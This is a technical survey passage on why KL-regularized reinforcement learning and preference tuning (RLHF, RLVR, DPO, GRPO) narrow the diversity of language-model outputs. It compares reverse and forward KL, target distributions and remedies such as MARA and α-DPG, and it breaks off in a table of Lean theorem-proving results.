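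*Direct Preference Optimization* credits the penalty with maintaining diversity and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible response.

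The effect is easy to see when the penalty is written out in full:

J(π) = E_π[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + β × (entropy of π).

The last term is a bonus for variety, so the penalty makes the optimum more varied than it would be under reward alone. The objective as a whole is still a reverse KL to p, and only this fact can support the claim that tuning loses peaks of its target.

### Supervised fine-tuning runs in the other direction

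SFT does not use a reward. Like pretraining, it minimises a forward KL divergence, in this case from the distribution of example responses to the policy, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley note. The only part of that divergence that depends on the policy is the average negative log-probability of the examples, which is the SFT loss.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat planning as finding a path through a graph, with one token per node. They assume that the model's choice of next node depends only on the current node and the destination, and show that the best SFT model then picks each next node as often as the training examples do. If seven of ten examples with the same current node and destination go left, the model goes left 70% of the time.

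### DPO has the same ideal target but a different loss

DPO begins with step 1 of the derivation, which expresses a reward in terms of its own target. It adds the Bradley-Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The unknown β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* then puts the policy in the place of p and minimises, over pairs with a winner w and a loser l,

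−log σ(β log [π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log [π(l)/π_ref(l)]).

The DPO loss is a classification loss that measures how well the policy's probabilities predict the annotators' choices. It is lowest at π = p if those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparison pairs cover every response, and the policy can represent any distribution. Under these ideal conditions, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy.

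The DPO loss averages over pairs that developers collect before training, not over the policy's own samples, so away from the optimum it differs from KL(π||p). With many labels per pair, the loss equals, up to a constant, a forward KL from the annotators' choice probabilities to those the policy implies. Both distributions are over two outcomes, "a wins" and "b wins", rather than over responses.

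Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO minimises the forward KL from p to the policy. Their theorem concerns a generalised loss that compares K responses from the SFT model, weighted by a reward model's scores, as K grows without limit. Ordinary DPO compares two responses and labels one the winner, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

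The EXO paper also examined 256 continuations of one film-review prompt. The DPO policy gave too much probability to continuations that were unlikely under the reference model, while the policy trained with EXO, the paper's own reverse-KL method, closely matched the target among the likely ones. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result hardly suggests that DPO is the more mode-seeking of the two.

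Fixed pairs also leave much of the policy unconstrained. If the policy halves the probability of both responses in a pair and moves the freed probability to a response outside the data, the loss for that pair does not change. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) accordingly finds that guarantees for DPO with a reverse-KL penalty can fail when the data cover only some of the responses.

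When each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, so it has no finite optimum, whatever the value of β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this overfitting left even preferred responses with almost no probability.

Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods agree only if the RLHF optimum ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. The optimum doesn't always do this. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the reward gap is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The RLHF optimum multiplies the preferred response's odds against the rejected one by e², about 7.4, so the rejected response is still about 13.5 times as likely.

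This is an odd property of RLHF, but DPO shares it when labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Annotators would then choose the preferred response 55% of the time, and the DPO loss would be lowest at the same ratio of 13.5. The two methods give different results when every pair has one fixed label, even if the reference model ranks the responses correctly.

To say that "DPO minimises reverse KL" is therefore accurate about the objective behind its derivation, but not about the loss that it computes.

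### Right-or-wrong rewards as the penalty shrinks

In RLVR the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The target then multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by e^(1/β). If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the target is right 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. The correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another at every β.

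In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove that as β falls to 0, the target tends to the reference model with its wrong answers removed. If the reference model gives three correct proofs probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and everything else it writes is wrong, the limit gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the lowest KL divergence to the reference model. A policy that matched it could still produce every correct answer the reference model can.

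Developers can also aim at this target without reinforcement learning, by using rejection sampling fine-tuning. They sample answers from the reference model, discard the wrong ones and run SFT on the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this method minimises forward KL to the filtered distribution.

With reverse KL, the incentive to keep every correct answer weakens as β shrinks. A model that keeps only a share m of the target has a reverse KL of −log m, as before, so J is β log(1/m) below its maximum. At β = 0.05, dropping half of the target lowers J by 0.035, as much as losing 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. At β = 0.001, it lowers J by only 0.0007. Kruszewski and colleagues make a similar point about the gradient, in which the reward term has a weight of 1/β and, when β is small, far outweighs the term that preserves diversity.

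At β = 0 that incentive is gone. J equals accuracy, so every distribution over correct answers scores 1. A policy that always writes the third proof scores the same as one that keeps all three in their original proportions. The formula for p divides by β, so it no longer applies, and the reverse KL to p is undefined.

### Without a penalty, training dynamics decide

Some developers set β to 0, as Kruszewski and colleagues note, and the Olmo 3 models are an example. Common algorithms still limit the size of each update, but this ties the policy to its previous version, not to the reference model. With β at 0, many policies are optimal, and the one a run ends on depends on its starting point and the path training takes.

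Even exact gradient ascent favours the answers that are already common. Give each response one adjustable score, as in the softmax parameterisation described earlier, and let A be the policy's accuracy. The slope of A with respect to the score of response i is π(i)(r(i) − A). For two correct answers a and b, the log of π(a)/π(b) therefore changes at a rate proportional to

(π(a) − π(b)) × (1 − A).

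As long as the policy still makes mistakes, training keeps raising the probability of the likelier correct answer relative to the other. Suppose two correct answers, a and b, start at 0.3 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 on a wrong answer. By the time accuracy reaches 95%, a is about eleven times as likely as b, up from three times. The filtered target would have kept the ratio at three. Real models share parameters between responses, so the numbers will differ, but in this example the ratio grows even though the reward is accurate and the model can represent both answers.

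Sampling adds to the effect. Wang and colleagues show that with this reward and no penalty, each step of basic policy-gradient training has the same loss as SFT on the correct responses the policy has just produced. The target therefore moves with the policy, whereas in rejection sampling from a frozen model it is fixed. A correct answer that happens to be missing from one batch loses probability and is less likely to appear in the next. They also prove that once the policy no longer makes wrong moves, the expected divergence between a uniform choice among valid moves and the policy's choice never decreases.

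Their experiments trained a one-layer transformer to find paths in a graph of 100 nodes, and measured diversity by counting the distinct correct paths among 100 samples for the same pair of endpoints. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% training accuracy and kept losing diversity until it produced only one path per pair. Further training then reduced accuracy on new pairs. With a penalty, the model still produced many paths but had lower training accuracy.

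The decline after perfect accuracy, however, depends on the theorem's assumption that every correct path earns a reward of 1 with nothing subtracted. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward. When all the answers are correct, the difference is zero, so the reward produces no update and this source of drift stops. The earlier advantage of common answers over rare ones remains, because subtracting an average does not change the direction of the exact gradient.

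### The penalty that the software computes

Even developers who keep the penalty may not be applying the one they intended. The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so software estimates it from sampled tokens. Two common estimates are K1, which is log(π/π_ref) for the sampled token, and K3, which is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. Both are correct on average, but K3 usually has less noise.

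Their gradients are another matter. Changing the policy changes both the log ratio of a given sample and the chance of drawing that sample, and automatic differentiation of the estimate captures only the first effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and published algorithms. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 both as deductions from the reward and as terms in the loss, with these results when the samples come from the current policy:

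| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The intended one | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero, so no penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

GRPO popularised using the K3 estimator in the loss. This pulls the policy towards the reference model through KL(π_ref||π). That is forward KL with the reference model as the target, although Tang and Munos call it "reverse".

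The optimum also changes. Tang and Munos show that when a response is a single choice, the policy converges to βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.1, this optimum is right 91% of the time, compared with 99.96% for the intended target. Correct answers again keep their relative proportions. The result is less clear for sequences of many tokens, because the software averages the token-level terms over the policy's own text, and the outcome is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

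The error affects accuracy in practice. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems at β = 0.05. Accuracy with K1 in the reward was higher than with K3 in the loss, by an average of 6% in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests outside the training domain. The researchers measured accuracy, not variety, so we cannot tell from this experiment which version keeps more distinct answers.

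### The standard explanation as an argument

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the diversity lost in reinforcement learning to the reverse KL that it implicitly minimises. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the explanation runs:

1. Tuning minimises the reverse KL from the policy to p.
2. Minimising reverse KL drops some of the target's peaks.
3. Therefore, tuning drops some of the peaks of p.

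The first premise is a mathematical identity for RLHF and RLVR, provided that β is above 0 and the software computes the gradient correctly. DPO has the same ideal target but minimises a different objective, GRPO's usual penalty corresponds to the opposite direction of KL divergence, and training without a penalty has no target distribution p to fit. The argument as it stands does not explain any loss of diversity in models tuned in these three ways.

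The conclusion also applies only to the peaks of p, not to those of the reference model. If the reward has made an answer rare in p, a policy that rarely gives that answer is fitting its target correctly.

The second premise is false as stated, because the optimum drops peaks only if the policy cannot represent p. Ji and colleagues give a reason to think that language models cannot represent it. A reward model scores a finished response, while the policy must choose one token at a time, and earlier work in complexity theory proved that token-by-token models cannot represent every distribution of the form π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. The proof does not show that the targets of ordinary preference tuning are among the distributions they cannot represent, or that a large model would approximate those targets so poorly that it lost a whole peak.

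## Is the divergence or the target to blame?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the target itself can lack diversity, whereas the standard explanation assumes that the target has several peaks and that reverse KL loses some of them. The paper derives the policy that would solve the training problem perfectly and finds that, under common settings, it would give nearly all of its probability to one answer. A policy that matched such a target would lose its variety whichever divergence was used in training.

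### What the target does to two answers

Taking logarithms of the ratio rule from the previous section gives, for any two answers a and b under the target p,

log [p(a)/p(b)] = log [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β.

The first term on the right measures how much more likely one answer is than the other under the reference model. The second is the difference in their rewards, divided by β.

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, only the second term remains. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the log odds are 100 and the odds are about 10⁴³ to 1. If the reward follows the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that annotators would choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, so the target turns an almost even split into near-certainty. But with a β of 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the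 same gap gives odds of only 7.4 to 1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same target, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its argument is that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so the target does too. The premise is correct, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero, and an answer with one chance in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

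When two answers have equal rewards, the second term vanishes and only the reference model's odds remain, so a correct answer that starts 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely at every β. Adding an entropy bonus alongside the penalty changes these odds. The appendix to GX-Chen and colleagues' paper shows that a bonus with weight η raises the reference model's probabilities to the power β/(β + η), which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1 when η = β. The bonus also flattens the differences between good and bad text, much as a high sampling temperature does.

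In the remaining case, the answers differ in both reward and reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1, but the reference model makes the first about 6.7 times as likely. The log odds in the reference model are 1.9, so the target makes the two answers equally likely when β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. The first answer is more likely under the target when β is above that value, and the second is more likely when β is below it.

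| β | Target odds, familiar answer to better answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 11 billion |

In an experiment with a small policy that had 100 possible outputs, the trained policy's preference did switch from one answer to the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.1. The two answers' probabilities stay within a factor of three of each other only while β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. A developer could tune β to balance one such pair, but a real prompt has many acceptable answers with different rewards and starting probabilities, and no single β balances them all.

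### A forward-KL penalty is not a forward-KL fit

Some developers replace the usual penalty, KL(π||π_ref), with the forward KL, KL(π_ref||π), because it has a reputation for covering mass. Others make the same change by accident when they use the K3 estimate in GRPO. GX-Chen and colleagues show that optimizing the resulting objective is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any target distribution.

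A forward-KL fit to p raises the log-probability of samples drawn from p, as SFT would if p could supply the examples. Swapping the penalty to forward KL leaves the reward term as an average over the policy's own samples. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this difference matters by comparing the derivatives of the two objectives with respect to π(y), the probability of one response. For a forward-KL fit to a fixed distribution h, the derivative is h(y)/π(y), up to a constant. For the penalised reward, it is r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y). If we set these proportional and solve for h, the answer contains π itself, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, so outside those cases the penalised reward is not equivalent to a forward-KL fit to any fixed target.

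The objective still has an optimum, the one that Tang and Munos found for GRPO's usual penalty. At that point r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y) must equal the same constant, Λ, for every response, because otherwise moving probability between two responses would improve the score. Rearranging gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one.

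If two equally likely answers have rewards 1 and 0 and β is 0.1, then Λ is about 1.0525, and the optimum gives the better answer a probability of 0.05/0.0525, or about 95%, and the worse one about 5%. Under the reverse penalty, the better answer would get more than 99.99%. The forward penalty keeps more probability on the worse answer here, but it doesn't raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

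GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from results like these that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference model, and not on the direction of the penalty. That is fair for equal rewards, but their formulas show that direction can matter a great deal when the rewards are nearly equal and β is very small. For two equally likely answers with rewards 1 and 0.9, a β of 0.001 gives odds of 200 to 1 under the forward penalty and 10⁴³ to 1 under the reverse. A user who asks ten times will probably see only one answer in either case, but a developer who draws a thousand samples will see both only with the forward penalty. At β = 0.1, the direction hardly matters, because the odds are 2.4 to 1 under the forward penalty and 2.7 to 1 under the reverse.

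The forward penalty also doesn't always keep the policy closer to its starting point, because it barely penalizes adding probability to text that the reference model almost never writes. If the reference model gives the only correct answer a probability of one in a million and β is 0.1, the optimal policy is right 90% of the time under the forward penalty and 2% of the time under the reverse penalty.

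*GIST* (2026) describes a real forward-KL fit, which trains on a fixed pool of responses weighted to approximate samples from p. A wrong response gets e^(−1/β) times the weight of a correct response to the same prompt, or about 1/22,000 at β = 0.1. The method reverses the direction of the KL divergence but keeps the same target p, so a perfect fit would reproduce p's odds, even where they are 10⁴³ to 1.

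### One prompt with two right answers

To test the argument on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 at random with equal probability. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several random seeds and values of β between 0.001 and 0.03. Most runs reached a reward close to 1. All but one of the runs with the ordinary reward ended up giving a single number every time, and most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model already preferred.

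Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves the divergence alone and changes the reward. In each batch it finds the responses that score above a threshold and picks as the anchor, z, the one that the reference model considers most likely. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)],

while the responses below it keep their own. Inserting this reward into the formula for the target cancels π_ref(y), so every good response gets the same probability. The correction can be very small. If the base model says 1 four times as often as 2 and β is 0.01, MARA raises the reward for a 2 from 1 to 1.014.

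With MARA, many runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often while keeping the right format. MARA also improved variety with either direction of the penalty.

In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, using a reward model to score the responses. They took 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and tested the trained model on different prompts with a different reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, which judges each response against the average reward of the others in its group. "Distinct answers" in the table is an estimate of how many different kinds of answer appear among ten responses to one prompt.

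| Model | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Variety of meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, fell in every trained model and was lowest for MARA with the reverse penalty. The standard errors on the number of distinct answers, in the last column, are about 0.25, so the count for MARA with the reverse penalty is indistinguishable from those of GRPO and the untrained model. The forward version looks better on this count, by roughly two standard errors. Ordinary training had barely reduced the count, so MARA had little to restore.

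One possible reason for the mixed result is that MARA evens out probability across responses rather than ideas. An idea that the model can phrase in ten acceptable ways therefore gets ten times the probability of an idea it can phrase in only one, and an unusual phrasing gets a bonus merely for being unusual. This hardly matters when the task is to choose between two digits, but in chat it could easily make the wording more varied without making the meaning more varied.

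A drug-design trial supports the same conclusion. Limited to 10,000 reward evaluations, a model that writes molecules as text found on average 6,834 different high-scoring molecules with MARA and 6,569 without. On a measure of how many broadly different structures they covered, those molecules scored 59 with MARA and 67 without, a difference within the spread of the runs.

### The case for a varied target

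Kruszewski and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. Their target is the base model's distribution with incorrect answers filtered out, so it keeps the variety of the correct ones. They therefore attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence, which gradient descent minimises over a family of models too limited to match the target.

The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about what counts as a varied target. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, which rules out one that inherits a 15-to-1 preference from the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues compare the target with the base model, and by their standard the same target is varied.

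A fall in diversity is measured against the base model, so the second standard applies here. A preference the base model already had can explain why a tuned model lacks variety, but not why it has less variety than the base model.

Which side is right depends on the reward. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so in RLHF a small β makes the target much narrower than the reference model, and GX-Chen and colleagues' argument applies in full. In RLVR, all correct answers get the same reward, so the target's correct answers are exactly as varied as the reference model's, and any loss of diversity among them must come from a failure to match the target. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists equal rewards among the settings that tend to concentrate the target on one region. That holds only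 where the reference model already strongly favours one of the correct answers, as the preprint's introduction states.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) shows how easily the two explanations are confused. It attributes collapse to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, but it also describes the target, in the limit where reward dominates, as a single point at the response with the highest reward. Forward KL would have the same optimum for such a target, so changing the divergence would not prevent the collapse. The description is also wrong for right-or-wrong rewards, because every correct response shares the highest reward.

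### How a limited model can lose a varied target

Kruszewski and colleagues' explanation only works if the model cannot represent its target. Dymetman (2026), a co-author of Kruszewski's, works out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* how the loss of diversity would happen. When β is small, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large difference in diversity.

One of Dymetman's examples has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and divides probability among the correct outputs almost exactly as the filtered target does. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The first policy's total variation distance from the filtered target is 0.07, and the second's is 0.54. For any β below about 0.06, the second policy still scores better on the objective.

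Matching the target would score better on the objective than either alternative. Dymetman argues that a language model may be unable to match it, whereas collapse is easy. A model that always writes the same correct answer only has to learn one next token at each position, while one that reproduces the filtered target has to learn the right next-token probabilities wherever correct answers diverge.

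Dymetman then tests this on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The base model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy's third token is conditioned only on the second, so the policy cannot use the first token to determine which third token would match it.

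At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on one of them. The six sequences that lost nearly all their probability make up about 49% of the filtered target's probability. Dymetman's calculations use no sampling, so sampling error did not contribute to these results.

The policy in the same limited family that minimises forward KL stays far closer to the filtered target, but it is right only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. The experiment supports Kruszewski and colleagues' view that divergence matters when capacity is limited, and it shows how far the extra coverage can lower accuracy.

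It is less clear that large language models lack capacity in this way, because a transformer can look back at the first token, which the small policy could not do. Dymetman also removed the restriction, so that the policy family contained the target exactly. For small β, exact gradient descent from the base model still collapsed, because the steep early gradient towards correct answers dominated the path. Limited capacity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for collapse in this example, since the path that training takes can also cause it.

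Dymetman's formulas also suggest that a small β adds little accuracy in principle. If the base model is right 10% of the time, a β of 0.23 gives a target that is right 90% of the time. Lowering β from 0.1, where the target is almost always right, to 0.001 hardly changes the target but cuts the penalty for losing variety a hundredfold.

### Evidence that training goes beyond the target

The "1 or 2" experiment can test whether the target is to blame. The two numbers have equal rewards, so the target keeps the base model's odds between them at every β. A run that always outputs 1 would match this target only if the base model almost never output 2. In that case, 2 would hardly ever have appeared in training, and no run could plausibly have collapsed to it, yet some did. The base model's preference explains which number the runs collapsed to most often, but not why the other disappeared, so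 training must have reduced diversity below the target's.

Sampling noise is the most likely reason, since the KL penalty barely opposes it. Suppose the base model outputs 1 in 80% of its valid answers. A policy that never outputs 2 but otherwise matches the target has a reverse KL of −log 0.8, or 0.22. This lowers the objective by 0.007 at β = 0.03 and by 0.0002 at β = 0.001. While the policy still makes formatting mistakes, a batch that happens to contain extra 1s makes 1 more likely in the next batch, and a penalty this weak may never reverse the drift.

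MARA's success shows that the choice of target matters, but it doesn't show that the original target was collapsed. MARA makes the target more even, which also increases the penalty for dropping an answer. When the target is split evenly between the two numbers, the penalty for dropping either one is 0.69β, about three times the penalty for dropping 2 from the 80–20 target.

Without a KL penalty, collapse can happen even without noise. In the earlier example of exact gradient ascent, the likelier of two correct answers gains on the other as long as the policy makes mistakes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version and call the collapse inevitable. They describe the odds as growing exponentially, which overstates the speed when rewards are equal, because growth slows as accuracy improves. In the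 earlier example, the odds go from about 11 to 1 at 95% accuracy to about 24 to 1 at 99% and about 100 to 1 at 99.95%. Sinha and colleagues also say that a KL penalty only opposes the collapse, but the penalty changes the objective's optimum to p, which keeps both answers. The remaining question is whether training reaches p.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, without a penalty, every policy that is always correct is a stationary point, so further training does not restore the lost answers.

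d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, provide a larger test. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or reaching a number by arithmetic, and a program identifies which solution each response gives. They measure the probability that two correct responses to the same problem give different solutions. Because this measure ignores wrong answers, the filtered target would score the same as the base model.

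d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, and the variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before this training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. A target that inherits the base model's preferences cannot explain a drop this large.

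A separate experiment trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters with a KL penalty and varied the penalty's weight, β. A larger β preserved more variety, but the model solved fewer problems within eight attempts. This is what we would expect if the penalty limits how far the model drifts from the reference model.

Their own remedy stores one example of each correct solution the model has found and keeps training on the stored examples with an SFT loss. This changes both the target and the divergence, so its success alone doesn't show which change helped. In one comparison, they weighted the stored solutions either equally or in proportion to how often the model had found them, and changed nothing else. Equal weights preserved more variety, including about 0.6 more solutions per problem in graph colouring, with no overall difference in correctness. The loss was the same in both versions, so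 the difference in variety came from the target.

Early stopping, by contrast, usually leaves a policy more varied than a very narrow target. The Qwen3-1.7B runs lasted about 235 steps, far too few to reach odds of 10⁴³ to 1. In a simple case with two answers and no penalty, a reward gap of 0.1 separates them only a tenth as fast as a gap of 1. The formula for p therefore overstates how much variety RLHF removes in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is mainly about the final optimum. But early stopping cannot explain the ModeBench results, where the policy became less varied than both its starting point and its target.

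No published experiment cleanly separates the effect of limited capacity from that of the training path in a large language model. Kruszewski and colleagues propose one for future work, in which training would start with a mass-covering alpha-divergence and gradually raise α towards reverse KL. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at the high α throughout, the training path would matter, but if the two ended up alike, the cause would be the optimum that a limited model can reach.

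### A precedent from image generation

Researchers had a similar argument about generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator often learns to produce only a few kinds of image, even when the training data contain many. In the ideal case, the original GAN method minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the data and from the model to an equal mixture of the two. This divergence behaves somewhat like reverse KL, and many people thought it explained why GANs produced sharp images.

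Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) concludes that something other than the divergence drives mode collapse. Goodfellow changed his mind because GANs trained to minimise forward KL still produced sharp images and still tended to select a small number of modes. A later survey, *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), accordingly treats the divergence and the training algorithm as separate ways of understanding mode collapse.

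The evidence from images is mixed. *A Unified f-divergence Framework Generalizing VAE and GAN* (2022) tested a hybrid of a GAN and a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator, on handwritten digits. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the hybrid produced only two of the ten digits, but with KL it produced all ten. So changing the divergence can prevent collapse in one architecture but not in another.

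GANs are also an imperfect guide to language models. A GAN estimates its divergence through a discriminator that is still learning, so the generator and discriminator can fall out of balance. Tuning a language model with RLHF or RLVR has no direct equivalent of this problem, because the target's probability for any response can be calculated up to a constant.

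## Experiments that change the divergence

Papers describe two kinds of experiment as changing the divergence. One keeps the target distribution and changes the divergence used to fit the policy to it. The other keeps the reward and changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Only the first tests the standard explanation directly, because changing the penalty also changes the optimal policy.

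### Early work on both changes

In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) kept the target distribution fixed and changed the divergence used to fit the policy to it. Their method, f-DPG, samples responses from the policy and gives each one the reward −f′(π/p), where π is the response's probability under the policy, p is its probability under the target, and f′ is the slope of the convex function that defines the divergence. Apart from constants, this reward is log(p/π) for reverse KL and p/π for forward KL. A response that the policy produces a thousandth as often as the target does gets a reward of 6.9 under reverse KL and 1,000 under forward KL. They found no divergence that was best for every target. The Jensen-Shannon divergence often gave a good compromise between matching the target and keeping variety, and frequently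 did much better than forward KL.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) changed the penalty instead, in the objective from which DPO is derived. With a general f-divergence as the penalty, the best policy satisfies

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant,

and the constant cancels between the two responses in a pair, as β log Z does in ordinary DPO. For forward KL, the implied reward is −βπ_ref(y)/π(y). Raising a preferred response above its reference probability can then add at most β to the gap between the two responses, however far it rises. Under reverse KL the gain has no limit, so training has more reason to keep concentrating on preferred responses. The paper reports a trade-off of this kind: reverse KL fitted the annotators' preferences best but gave the least variety, and forward KL gave more variety with a worse fit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence lay between them.

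### The reward in alpha-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues applied f-DPG to the alpha family, using the base model with its wrong answers removed as the target. Their method, α-DPG, gives each sampled answer the reward

[(p/π)^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α).

The table works this out for a few cases.

| Sampled answer | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, at a tenth of its target probability | 6.2 | 2.3 |
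| Correct, at its target probability | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, at ten times its target probability | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Wrong | −1.3 | −1000 |

At α = 0.25, the penalty on a correct answer that the policy gives ten times too often is almost as large as the penalty on a wrong answer. At α = 0.999, the penalty on a wrong answer is over 400 times the penalty on that correct answer, so avoiding errors matters far more than balancing the correct answers.

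The top row also describes the start of training on a problem that the base model solves 10% of the time. Removing the wrong answers multiplies the probability of every correct one by ten, while the policy still matches the base model. Calculating p requires the base model's success rate on each problem, which the method estimates from the four answers it has just sampled. Measuring the rate beforehand with 128 samples made no clear difference.

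The software drops the formula's division by 1 − α, so a wrong answer always scores −1. At α = 0.999, every correct answer then scores close to 0, and the method becomes ordinary training on a right-or-wrong reward. The software also caps the reward at 10, because training was unstable without a cap when α was 0.5 or less. At α = 0, the cap applies to any correct answer that the model gives less than an eleventh of its target probability. At α = 0.25, the threshold is about a twenty-fourth. The cap therefore weakens the push towards correct answers whose probability is far too low, which are the ones a mass-covering divergence is supposed to recover. It also means that the run at α = 0 is not an exact forward-KL fit.

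A formula that Kruszewski and colleagues prove separates accuracy from variety. If A is the probability that the policy is right, and π_A is the policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled, then for α between 0 and 1

D_α(π, p) = (1 − A^α) / [α(1 − α)] + A^α D_α(π_A, p).

The left-hand term depends only on accuracy. As α approaches 1, it grows without limit for any policy that makes mistakes, while the other term stays finite. The example has three possible answers. The middle one is wrong, and the target assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other two.

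| Policy | α near 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 34.1 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.05 | 10.6 |

Near α = 0, the even policy has the lowest divergence, although it is wrong a third of the time. At α = 0.99, it has by far the highest, and the divergence barely penalizes the last policy for almost never giving one of the two correct answers.

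### Proving theorems in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. A hard theorem may have only a few proofs that the model can find, so it helps to try varied proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems, keeping 200 others for testing. Each training run lasted 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step. Each trained model then wrote 256 proofs for every test problem.

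| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
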